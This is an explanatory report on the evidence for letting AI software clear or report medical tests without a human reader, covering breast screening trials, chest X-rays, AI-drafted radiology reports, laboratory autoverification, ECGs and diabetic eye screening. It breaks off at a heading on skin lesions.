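AITIC's higher detection rate does not show that leaving images unread is harmless, because the strategy also gave radiologists the software's help with the images they still read. All the extra cancers came from those images, since software cannot find a cancer in an image it clears. Only the cleared images can show the effect of removing the readers.

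According to OncoDaily, the two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by double reading. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, the software had cleared 11, and radiologists using the software had looked at the other 13 and not recalled the women. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) leaves out those 13 when it compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison for the whole strategy is 24 missed cancers against 54. For the decision not to read low-risk images, it is 11 missed cancers against the work of reading 19,917 examinations.

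Eleven cancers among 31,301 women is 3.5 per 10,000, slightly less than the 4.4 that a second reader is usually credited with finding. They were hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical states that ten of the 11 (91%) had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. A single radiologist reading all the cleared images might therefore have found about six, or one for every 3,300 readings. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 66 hours per cancer. A second reader would have found the other five, taking about 80 hours for each.

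Whether that is a good use of radiologists' time depends on how scarce they are and what else they could be doing. Reading low-risk images also leads to some healthy women being recalled unnecessarily. In a Norwegian study of stored mammograms, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, examinations with scores of 1 to 5 accounted for 1.6% of the cancers found at screening but 38.7% of the false positives.

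The results of AITIC may depend on the type of image. About 55% of the women had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, and the rest had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. Nine of the 11 cancers that the software missed were on tomosynthesis. Judging by the reported savings in reading, it missed about ten cancers per 10,000 tomosynthesis examinations it cleared, and about two per 10,000 mammograms. Among women who had tomosynthesis, the AI strategy also found no more cancers than double reading. A programme that uses tomosynthesis would therefore save a lot of reading with the AI strategy, but would have less reason to expect better detection.

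The rate of two per 10,000 for ordinary mammograms matches the rate in MASAI, where single readers found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. The Swedish readers knew the scores and the Spanish standard readers did not, so the match is mildly reassuring about omission errors in MASAI. But the rates are based on only two cancers and six, in different countries, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

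### Other software, countries and screening rounds

The two trials tested the same version of one product, so they provide little evidence about its competitors. Some evidence for another product, made by Lunit, comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial published in 2023 and described by AuntMinnie. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers in that trial, compared with 250 for two radiologists. This supports replacing the second reader, as MASAI does, but not leaving images unread by any radiologist.

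Even with the same product, a cut-off may not transfer between places. Scores of 1 to 7 should cover about 70% of examinations. They covered 76% in MASAI and 64% in AITIC, which used a different manufacturer's X-ray machines and screened women aged 50 to 71 instead of starting at 40. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 Norwegian examinations. Of these, 71% scored 1 to 7, and clearing them would have missed 3.1% of the cancers that radiologists found, compared with 5.6% in AITIC. A programme would need to test a cut-off on its own images before relying on it.

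The choice of cut-off also affects how many cancers the programme finds. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several options on 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Clearing examinations with AI scores of 1 to 5 would have halved the reading and reduced the cancers found from 61 to 60 per 10,000 women. Clearing all those with scores below 10 would have reduced the cancers found to 53 and cut recalls from 320 to 120. Some people might accept that trade-off, but the software cannot decide for them how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

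Countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram have less to gain from MASAI's method, which needed 11,547 readings per 10,000 women, about 15% more than single reading would. Such a country might adopt it to find more cancers, but to reduce radiologists' workload it would have to leave some images unread, as in AITIC. Its recall rate before adopting AI would also be different. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study in which radiologists recalled 7.2% of women after two-dimensional mammograms, almost four times the rate in MASAI's control group, while software alone would have recalled 14%. The software's negative predictive value was about 99.8% to 99.9%, similar to the radiologists', but such values are high largely because few screened women have cancer. If about six in 1,000 do, a program that cleared everyone would reach 99.4%.

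Radiologists also do more than look for tumours. MASAI recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because they had reported symptoms such as a lump. AITIC excluded women with symptoms or breast implants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. A real programme would need another way to identify these women before the software cleared them. Somebody also has to notice blurred or badly positioned images. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme leaves images unread. ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

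Both trials covered only one round of screening per woman. Software that is better at finding small tumours may find many in the first round and fewer in later ones. If the extra cancers in MASAI were dangerous ones caught early, the next round should find fewer advanced tumours, but if they were mostly overdiagnosed, it should find about as many as before. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the software more as evidence of its safety accumulates. A trial of newly installed software cannot measure that change.

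The largest gap in the evidence concerns interval cancers after AI-only clearance. AITIC could not measure them because every woman also received double reading, and cancers found that way could not later appear as interval cancers. Its count of 11 also leaves out cancers that both strategies missed, which may be numerous. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 24.3% of interval cancers had scores of 1 to 5. Two radiologists had also passed those mammograms, so another ordinary reading would not necessarily have helped.

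A randomised trial could compare AI-only clearance with a single reader for low-risk images and follow the women for two years. If all the cancers that AITIC's software cleared became interval cancers, they would add 3.5 per 10,000 to an interval cancer rate of about 17.6, an increase of 20%. The trial would have to be large, because MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out an increase of that size.

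Another Swedish trial suggests that some women at risk of an interval cancer need a different test more than another reader. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, which used software to select women at high risk after a normal mammogram and offered some of them an MRI scan. Late detection fell from 26 to five per 1,000, according to UA.News' *Sweden*, which defines late detection as any of the following: an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or spread to the lymph nodes. The randomised part included only 1,315 women, so these rates represent roughly 17 women and three women if the groups were of equal size. The trial used the software to add a test for a few women and did not reduce the number of mammogram readings.

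A much larger British trial began recruiting in late 2026. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women to take part at 30 sites over three years (*First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). The trial will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. British women are screened every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram. The trial should show whether MASAI's result holds with this longer gap between screenings. A specialist will still see every scan, so the trial will not measure how many interval cancers follow when no specialist reads the scan.

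## Chest X-rays and AI-drafted radiology reports

Readers check screening mammograms for one disease, but a chest X-ray may show a tumour, a broken rib, heart failure or a feeding tube in the wrong place, so software has much more to rule out before a hospital can leave the film unread. The shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a strong reason to try. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortage at 30%. Showing radiologists an AI result while they still read every film may save them very little time. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays, described in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reading time fell by 1.5 seconds a film, or about 7.8 hours in total for 11 radiologists over four months. To save more, a hospital could release some normal films without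 a human reading, or have software draft the report for a radiologist to check.

### How a threshold selects the normal films

Chest X-ray software often scores each film for many findings, so a developer who wants it to pick out normal films has to combine those scores into one. The commercial tool in a Danish study published in 2024 looked for up to 124 findings, 39 of which its developer considered unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*. The developer put the scores for the other 85 on a common scale and used the highest as the film's overall score, between 0 and 1. A film counts as normal if its score falls below a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, fewer films count as normal, but those films are less likely to contain something important.

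RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports a study in which two chest radiologists sorted 1,961 films from four hospitals into 1,231 with remarkable findings and 730 without. The researchers then compared thresholds at which the AI software would catch 98%, 99% or 99.9% of the remarkable films. The software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable films at the strictest threshold and 52.7% at the loosest. These figures imply that moving from the strictest to the loosest would clear about 206 more unremarkable films and miss about 23 more remarkable ones, or one extra miss for every nine extra films cleared. At the 98% threshold, the software missed a 67-year-old woman's tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but it caught the tumour at 99%. The radiologist who originally reported the film had referred her for a CT scan.

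At these settings, the software missed critical findings no more often than the radiologists had in their original reports, but its misses were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. He argues that software issuing normal reports must be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care.

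His group's 2023 study had defined normal more strictly, counting even chronic changes and anatomical variants as abnormal. The software caught 99.1% of abnormal films, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). It correctly cleared only 120 of 1,529 films (7.8%), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, though the share was 11.6% among outpatients. By 2024 Plesner estimated that software could report more than 20% of all films. Part of that rise probably came from counting minor findings as normal.

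Estimates of how many films software can clear are also hard to compare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports an average of 42.3% across 11 studies. But its figure for the 2023 Danish study, 28%, is a share of normal films, while its figure for a Moscow study, 54.8%, is a share of all films. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much work a hospital would save. Software can also clear a high share of films and still perform poorly. In an Indian study of more than a million films, it cleared 99.8% of them and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

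### Misses per 100,000 films

Two British evaluations counted clinically significant misses. The first, presented in 2024 and described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, tested ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The researchers compared its results with 82,761 existing reports by clinicians. ChestLink had enough confidence to classify 9,821 films as normal. Clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 of these, and the researchers judged 15 of the discrepancies clinically significant.

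*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which software analyses new films but does not influence patients' care. Over 12 months at five NHS hospital sites, the software, Annalise CXR Enterprise, classified 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal. Experts reviewed the films on which the software and the radiology report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or hidden behind other structures.

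The table gives the rates calculated from these counts, along with those for the Moscow study.

| Study | Films analysed | Films cleared | Misses | Misses per 100,000 films analysed | Misses per 100,000 films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, UK | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 15 clinically significant | 18 | 153 |
| Storey and colleagues, UK | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 clinically significant | 49 | 250 |
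| Moscow | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290 abnormal films | 50 | 92 |

Storey and colleagues estimate a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 misses among all the films analysed, including the 80% that the software called abnormal and a radiologist would still read. Among the films the software cleared, the miss rate was 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the rate that matters to a patient whose normal result comes from software alone.

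It also means that a radiologist reading the cleared films would find something significant in about one of every 400, or one of every 650 with ChestLink. In the AITIC breast screening trial, the estimate was one cancer for every 3,300 readings. The comparison is rough because not all the significant chest X-ray findings were cancers, but it suggests that reading the cleared films is a better use of time for chest X-rays than for mammograms. In a US study reported by Physics World, radiologists took an average of 189 seconds to document an X-ray without AI. At that pace, reading 400 films takes about 21 hours.

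The Moscow figures deserve less weight. The review that reports them, by the same research group, had to calculate most of its counts from published accuracy figures. It lists no false alarms among the 260,058 films the software did not clear. If that were correct, 45% of people having preventive X-rays would have abnormal films, more than twice the highest rate of disease the review gives. The study may have counted as abnormal every film the software did not clear.

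Like AITIC's count, the two British counts leave out anything that both the software and the human reader missed. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, an account of the LungIMPACT trial by one of the research centres involved, says that X-rays detect only four out of five lung cancers. The trial does give an idea of what a reader adds. It included 22 cancer patients whose films only the reader called abnormal. If nobody had read the films that the software called normal, these patients would have been in the same position as those whose films both had called normal, who waited months longer for a diagnosis. LungIMPACT used the software to reorder a queue, so a stricter threshold might have caught some of the 22.

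Storey and colleagues suggest that nearly a fifth of films could move down the reporting queue, since the software and the radiology report agreed that 18.5% of all films were normal. This is more cautious than leaving films unread, because someone would still read them and a miss would cause a delay. A hospital that released films unread would have to release the full 20% that the software called normal, because it would not know which ones a radiologist would have questioned.

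### What a normal result can leave out

Radiologists have not agreed on what a normal chest X-ray is. Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" may mean one thing for a healthy young patient and another for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. When an X-ray is taken after an operation, the reader has to distinguish expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. Nash and colleagues want a professional or regulatory definition of "normal" before hospitals use autonomous reporting, and want manufacturers to disclose the definition used to develop their products.

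A negative result from the software also covers only the findings it looks for. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* tested a product that a hospital used in routine practice. It looks for eight findings: fluid around the lung, pneumothorax, consolidation, collapsed lung tissue, a nodule or mass, fluid in the lung, lung opacity and fracture. If none of these scores above 50 out of 100, the display reads "No Findings". A film with a misplaced catheter or enlarged lymph nodes could therefore get that result even if the software worked as intended. The Danish researchers found both on films whose original reports had missed them.

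Even a correct result may not answer the doctor's question. Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan despite a normal X-ray. Unlike a radiologist who has read the referral, software that has only the image cannot recommend that scan.

AI performance may drift as a hospital's patients, X-ray machines or diagnostic criteria change. Hospitals can usually look for drift by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports, but with autonomous reporting, there are no radiologists' reports for the films that AI reports alone. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the films that AI classifies as normal. The sample would have to be large, because at the miss rate in Storey and colleagues' trial, 1,000 films classified as normal would contain only two or three significant misses. If the rate doubled, they would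 contain about five, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Reading the sample would also help radiologists stay familiar with how normal films look.

A strict threshold also affects the films that radiologists still read. The software in Storey and colleagues' trial labelled 80% of all films abnormal, but only 57% of those had an abnormality. The label may encourage radiologists who see it to report harmless features and order unnecessary tests, and it is of little use if they learn to ignore it.

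### Whether anyone releases these films unread

UK hospitals cannot currently let AI report chest X-rays autonomously because, as Nash and colleagues read the radiation rules, a human must sign the evaluation of every exposure. Oxipit's ChestLink has a European CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality. The mark allows Oxipit to sell it for this purpose but does not show that any hospital has switched the function on.

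The Moscow study comes closest to a precedent because its software sorted a live stream of X-rays, though sorting X-rays is different from sending patients results that no doctor has seen. In the US, the imaging chain SimonMed (2026) announced that it was "exploring" autonomous chest X-ray reports. None of these sources identifies a hospital that currently releases chest X-ray results unread. The Danish and British studies all compared software with human readings of X-rays, so they measured what the software would have missed but not the effect on patients.

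At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, two radiologists debated the more ambitious proposal of having AI interpret every chest X-ray, normal or not. According to Klenske, who covered the debate for the meeting's daily bulletin, Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine called this "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He argued that AI lacks the reasoning and understanding of context that complex cases require, and that hospitals could save time by having it draft reports instead. Saurabh Jha of the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania replied that there is no point in using AI if a radiologist has to check every film. In his view, doctors no longer use chest X-rays to make diagnoses, only to manage known disease and confirm that procedures have worked, so reading them no longer requires a medical degree. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*,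 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter.

Jha is right that checking every film uses up much of the time that AI could save. His claim about diagnosis does not hold for English general practice, where a chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. If a film's main purpose is to confirm the position of tubes, software that doesn't look for tubes is a poor replacement for a reader. Gefter's objection is strongest for complex films and weaker against releasing only those that software classifies as normal with high confidence. A hospital could agree with him about full automation and still want to try this more limited use.

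### How good the drafts are

Radiologists still check the AI's output when it drafts reports, but what they check changes. Palmer (2026) explains in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the newer models draft many of the findings themselves instead of highlighting a spot for the radiologist to describe.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a South Korean study in which Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues tested a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. Its developer, Soombit.ai, had trained it on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. Seven chest radiologists judged 88.4% of the AI reports acceptable with no more than minor revision, compared with 89.2% of reports written by radiologists. They accepted 66.8% of the AI reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' reports without any revision. Some of the changes they wanted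 may have reflected taste more than error.

The model's reports identified 81.2% of the X-rays with abnormalities that called for referral, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. Specificity was 81% for the model and 93.6% for the radiologists. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI reports would identify 81 of them and raise 171 false alarms, while the radiologists' reports would identify 59 and raise 58. A radiologist checking the AI drafts would therefore spend much of her effort removing false findings. Most of the seven judges did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

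Results for one model do not carry over to another. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford interviewed for RSNA's article, compared four models and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with hallucinations from 5% to 55%. She defines a hallucination as a mention of something the model never received, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that did not take place.

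The same model can also perform differently at a new site. SimonMed tested a drafting model on patients from 143 of its outpatient centres. The model, which had been trained on more than five million pairs of X-rays and reports, detected 62.6% of lung nodules. After further training on more than 150,000 of SimonMed's own examinations, it detected 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity.

### Company figures and FDA designations

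Much of the evidence on AI drafting comes from developers, who report large benefits. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, December 2026) describes an evaluation of First Read, Aidoc's drafting tool, on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. When clinicians used the tool, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. Yesil does not say who ran or funded the evaluation, or what counted as a discrepancy. The original error rate is also missing, so readers cannot tell how many patients a 31% reduction would affect.

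Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had given First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation. This status is meant to speed up patients' access to promising devices, but it does not authorize their sale. In the same announcement, Aidoc listed errors, inconsistencies and automation bias as known risks of AI-drafted reports.

Harrison.ai received the same designation for Harrison.Rad 2, which takes earlier scans and the patient's history into account. *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the model cut reporting time by 49% in preliminary studies and identified 63% of the abnormalities that unaided radiologists had missed. The second figure does not measure how many false findings the model added or how many of the radiologists' correct findings it left out, and both matter if a radiologist starts from its draft. The company's material on the previous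 version, *Meet Harrison.Rad 1.5, our next-gen foundation model*, emphasises results on simulated British radiology exams and warns that no regulator has cleared that model for clinical use.

A more detailed company study has the same gap. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports an internal analysis of 237,905 examinations that radiologists had originally interpreted without AI, in which the company's models increased detection by an average of about 40% across 50 conditions. Expert radiologists confirmed the extra findings without knowing whether each came from the AI or the original report, which makes the result more credible. But they reviewed only cases in which the AI or the original radiologist had flagged something, so the analysis could not count findings that both had missed. Mosaic also has a commercial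 interest in both the models and their use. It belongs to Radiology Partners, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, and radiologists in a Radiology Partners practice are already using the models under a research protocol.

### Checking sentences instead of marks

A mark on an image shows the radiologist where to look, but to check a sentence such as "no pneumothorax" she has to search the edges of both lungs. To check that a nodule has not grown, she has to open the earlier scan and compare it with the current one. She also can't tell from the wording which statements to check, because a false one can be as fluent as a true one.

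Errors also add up across a report. If each of a draft's ten statements independently has a 99% chance of being right, about one draft in ten will contain an error. The radiologist then has to find one wrong statement among nine right ones. Correcting it may mean rewriting several sentences, whereas she can dismiss a false mark at once. Hong warns that revising a draft can be as much work as writing a report from scratch, which gives a busy reader a reason to leave a doubtful phrase in.

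Several studies have found that drafts save time. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists took 34.2 seconds per chest X-ray without a draft and 19.8 seconds with one, and the quality of their reports improved. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a later study led by Hong, in which reading time fell by about a quarter and radiologists accepted more of the drafts as the trial went on. They may have become better at judging the drafts or started checking them less carefully.

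The US study that Physics World reported tested AI drafts in everyday work at the hospital network Northwestern Medicine. Across 23,960 X-rays, average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 reports written with AI and 16 written without it. These similar counts are reassuring about errors that somebody noticed, but they are weak evidence about errors nobody noticed, because a finding that both the draft and the radiologist left out leads to a correction only if someone discovers it later.

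In the pilot study *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 to write simulated draft reports and inserted one to three errors in half of them. With these drafts, average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. But only three radiologists took part, so the study could have missed a substantial increase in errors.

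A radiologist can protect herself by reading the images before opening the draft. a2z Radiology AI (2026), which makes a European-certified drafting tool for CT scans, states that the physician independently reviews the complete study. A radiologist who does this saves time only on writing. A shorter average reading time does not show whether she spent less time writing or less time examining the images.

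In Mosaic's system, the model lists separate observations, the radiologist confirms, edits or rejects each one, and the software writes the report from those that remain. This makes it harder to approve a paragraph without considering each claim in it, but it does not help with a tumour that the model never listed.

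## Laboratory tests, ECGs, eye and skin images, and tissue slides

Hospital laboratories in many countries release blood results every day that no person has read, which UK hospitals cannot yet do with chest X-ray reports. In autoverification, software compares each result with written rules, releases it if it passes them all and holds it for a person if it fails any. Human review varies widely across other routine tests. Some skin lesion software discharges patients from cancer investigation by itself, while the instructions for one cervical screening system require a person to view every image it selects.

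### How a laboratory releases a blood result

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software applies all the rules at once. Any result that breaks a rule goes to a specialist in clinical biochemistry, along with the rule it broke.

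The table applies these rules to an invented patient. Her potassium was 4.0 mmol/L six weeks ago and is 4.7 today, both within an assumed normal range of 3.5 to 5.1.

| Rule | What stops a result | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyser has misread control samples with known values | Pass |
| Analyser warning | The analyser reports a fault, such as a clotted sample | Pass |
| Serum index | Burst red cells or another interfering substance could distort the test | Pass |
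| Measurement range | The value is beyond what the analyser can measure | Pass |
| Critical value | The value is dangerous enough that the laboratory must tell the clinician | Pass |
| Consistency | The value does not fit the patient's other results | Pass |
| Release limits | For potassium, the value is outside the normal range | Pass |
| Change from last result | Potassium has changed by more than 14.4% within 90 days | Fail (17.5%) |

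A result of 4.5 would have gone straight to her doctor, because a 12.5% change is within the limit. At 4.7, the specialist has to consider whether her potassium has really risen or whether, for instance, someone put the wrong name on the tube.

The laboratory calculates the limit for this last rule, known as a delta check, from two sources of ordinary variation:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

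CV_A is the analyser's random variation and CV_W is the natural variation within one person, both in per cent. The formula includes √2 because the old and new results both vary. The factor of 1.96 sets the limit so that about one in 20 patients whose health has not changed will exceed it by chance. A laboratory can choose a looser limit to reduce false alarms. The laboratory in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* used a 99% level for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and its delta check stopped only 1.2% of results.

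Consistency rules can catch errors that would otherwise look like emergencies. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, an additive that prevents clotting. The usual form contains potassium, so a little of it in the wrong tube can make a healthy patient's potassium level look life-threatening. It also binds calcium, which lowers the calcium reading. The Turkish software flags possible contamination when potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium, magnesium or a liver enzyme called ALP is unusually low.

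The software released 71% of individual results, ranging from 98% for LDL cholesterol to 24% for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure. But it released every result from only 21% of tubes, which is about what you would expect if each tube had four or five tests and each result independently had a 71% chance of release. Specialists still had to review at least one result from most tubes, which may be why the median time to a result fell by only six minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones. For HbA1c alone, four versions of an autoverification system passed between 79% and 84% of results.

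### What standards require of the rules

The US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) covers autoverification in two guidance documents, AUTO10-A and AUTO15. According to Çinpolat's summary of them, each laboratory should fit the rules to its own patients and allow automatic release only when quality control is acceptable. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate and approve its release criteria before use and to review them regularly. Staff must be able to identify results held for review and to suspend automatic release quickly.

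The Turkish laboratory spent about six months validating the software. Staff fed in simulated results on both sides of each threshold, ran difficult samples such as those with burst red cells, and compared the software's decisions with real reports before switching it on one test at a time.

Autoverification also leaves more for a doctor to do than automatically releasing an X-ray report would, because the software releases a measurement and the doctor who ordered the test still has to decide what it means for the patient. She may notice a potassium value that makes no sense, though she is unlikely to spot one that is wrong but plausible.

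### Replacing the rules with a learned model

Written rules hold back many results that turn out to be fine. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compares a Thai hospital's rules with models trained on blood counts from that hospital. A count needed review if it contained abnormal cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's breakdown of white cells differed too much from a manual count. The table scales the results to 1,000 blood counts, of which 309 needed review. It shows the best model at two settings, each named after the share of those 309 counts it was meant to catch.

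| Per 1,000 blood counts | Written rules | Model, 95% setting | Model, 97.5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed review but released | 34 | 15 | 8 |
| Held for review unnecessarily | 376 | 128 | 215 |

The model did better than the rules on both measures at either setting. However, about 96% of the blood counts that needed review had a disagreement over the white cell breakdown, and fewer than 2% contained blasts, immature cells that can indicate leukaemia. The overall figures give these equal weight, so a laboratory would need to know the miss rate for blasts separately. The three inputs that influenced the model most were warnings the analyser already produces, which suggests that much of the gain came from combining existing warnings better.

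A learned model is also harder to check. A laboratory can test a potassium limit by entering values just above and below it, but it cannot do this for every combination of dozens of inputs. A specialist reviewing a held result may see a score instead of the rule that the result broke, so she has less idea where to look. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol also warn that accuracy can deteriorate over time. They left out the delta check because their method handled missing earlier results poorly, so a laboratory using their model would still need that rule.

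One compromise is to keep fixed rules for quality control, critical values and changes from the last result, and let a model decide which of the remaining results to pass. Another learned system, described in the review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, passed 88.14% of reports in a blinded test at a biochemistry laboratory. The pass rate measures the work saved, but not how many of those reports a specialist would have stopped.

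### ECG printouts that doctors have to confirm

The first attempt to interpret an ECG by computer dates from 1960, according to *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. Physicians are supposed to confirm the interpretations that ECG machines print. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advise against using these interpretations without expert oversight, according to *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation*.

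Specialists have good reason to check automatic ECG readings. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, researchers compared the computer's readings for 526 patients with their own and judged about 39% of the computer's readings wrong. Of the wrong readings, 58% missed an abnormality and 57% reported one that was not there, so some did both.

The software does better on some specific diagnoses, but doctors still miss many of its errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG printouts listed one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of these errors (60%), and 12 patients received unnecessary anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding.

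The study that *Black Box Warning* cites found that clinicians accepted about a quarter of such errors, compared with 40% in Sweden, but a similar share of wrongly labelled patients received unnecessary treatment in both. The Swedish doctors' check reduced total errors only if the doctors wrongly rejected fewer than 53 (about 6%) of the 899 correct printouts. The figures also exclude patients whose arrhythmia the software missed, because the study started from positive printouts.

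In some hospitals, a second physician, called an over-reader, later confirms the ECG printout without seeing the patient. *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* cites evidence that over-readers are more likely than the first reader to accept a wrong interpretation, perhaps because they lack the patient's history. A hospital that sends all its ECGs to a remote expert may therefore lose some of the protection it expects, unless the expert also receives the history.

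Newer neural networks can use an ECG to estimate things that a cardiologist cannot reliably read from it, such as whether the heart is pumping weakly. Confirming the result requires another test, usually an ultrasound of the heart, so the cardiologist has to decide which patients should have one.

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but timely detection and treatment can prevent most of the vision loss. Getting patients examined is difficult because eye specialists are scarce and many patients do not attend screening.

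In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first diagnostic AI in any specialty to give a result without a physician reading the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients, and that its manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics use it. A competitor, EyeArt, received FDA clearance in 2020 after a trial in which it had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

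With IDx-DR, staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks the photographs for retinopathy that is more than mild. If it finds any, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis. If it finds none, the patient returns for another test in a year. If the software cannot grade the photographs, staff take them again, with drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient if that fails too. In the trial, the software could grade the photographs of 96.1% of patients, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

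Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with gradable photographs have the disease. At the trial's accuracy, the software would refer 87 of them, along with 84 patients without it. It would miss the other 13, who would be told to return in a year. The specialist sees only the referred patients, so would not review the missed cases. Repeating the test yearly limits the harm because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, but only if patients return.

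This arrangement also depends on the software identifying photographs it cannot read, which it may fail to do. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested another product on 686 eyes at a public clinic in India. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. The software identified only 8% of these 50, or about four, as ungradable, so patients with unreadable photographs could have received an ordinary result when they needed a referral. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the central retina that can threaten sight.

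Published accuracy figures may hide this problem. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies left ungradable images out of their results. The same paper found that patients were more likely to attend follow-up appointments when AI had done the screening. In the ACCESS trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. An 87% chance of detection is a large improvement for patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination, but this argument for AI is much weaker in countries where trained graders already examine most patients.

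### Skin lesions that no dermatologist sees

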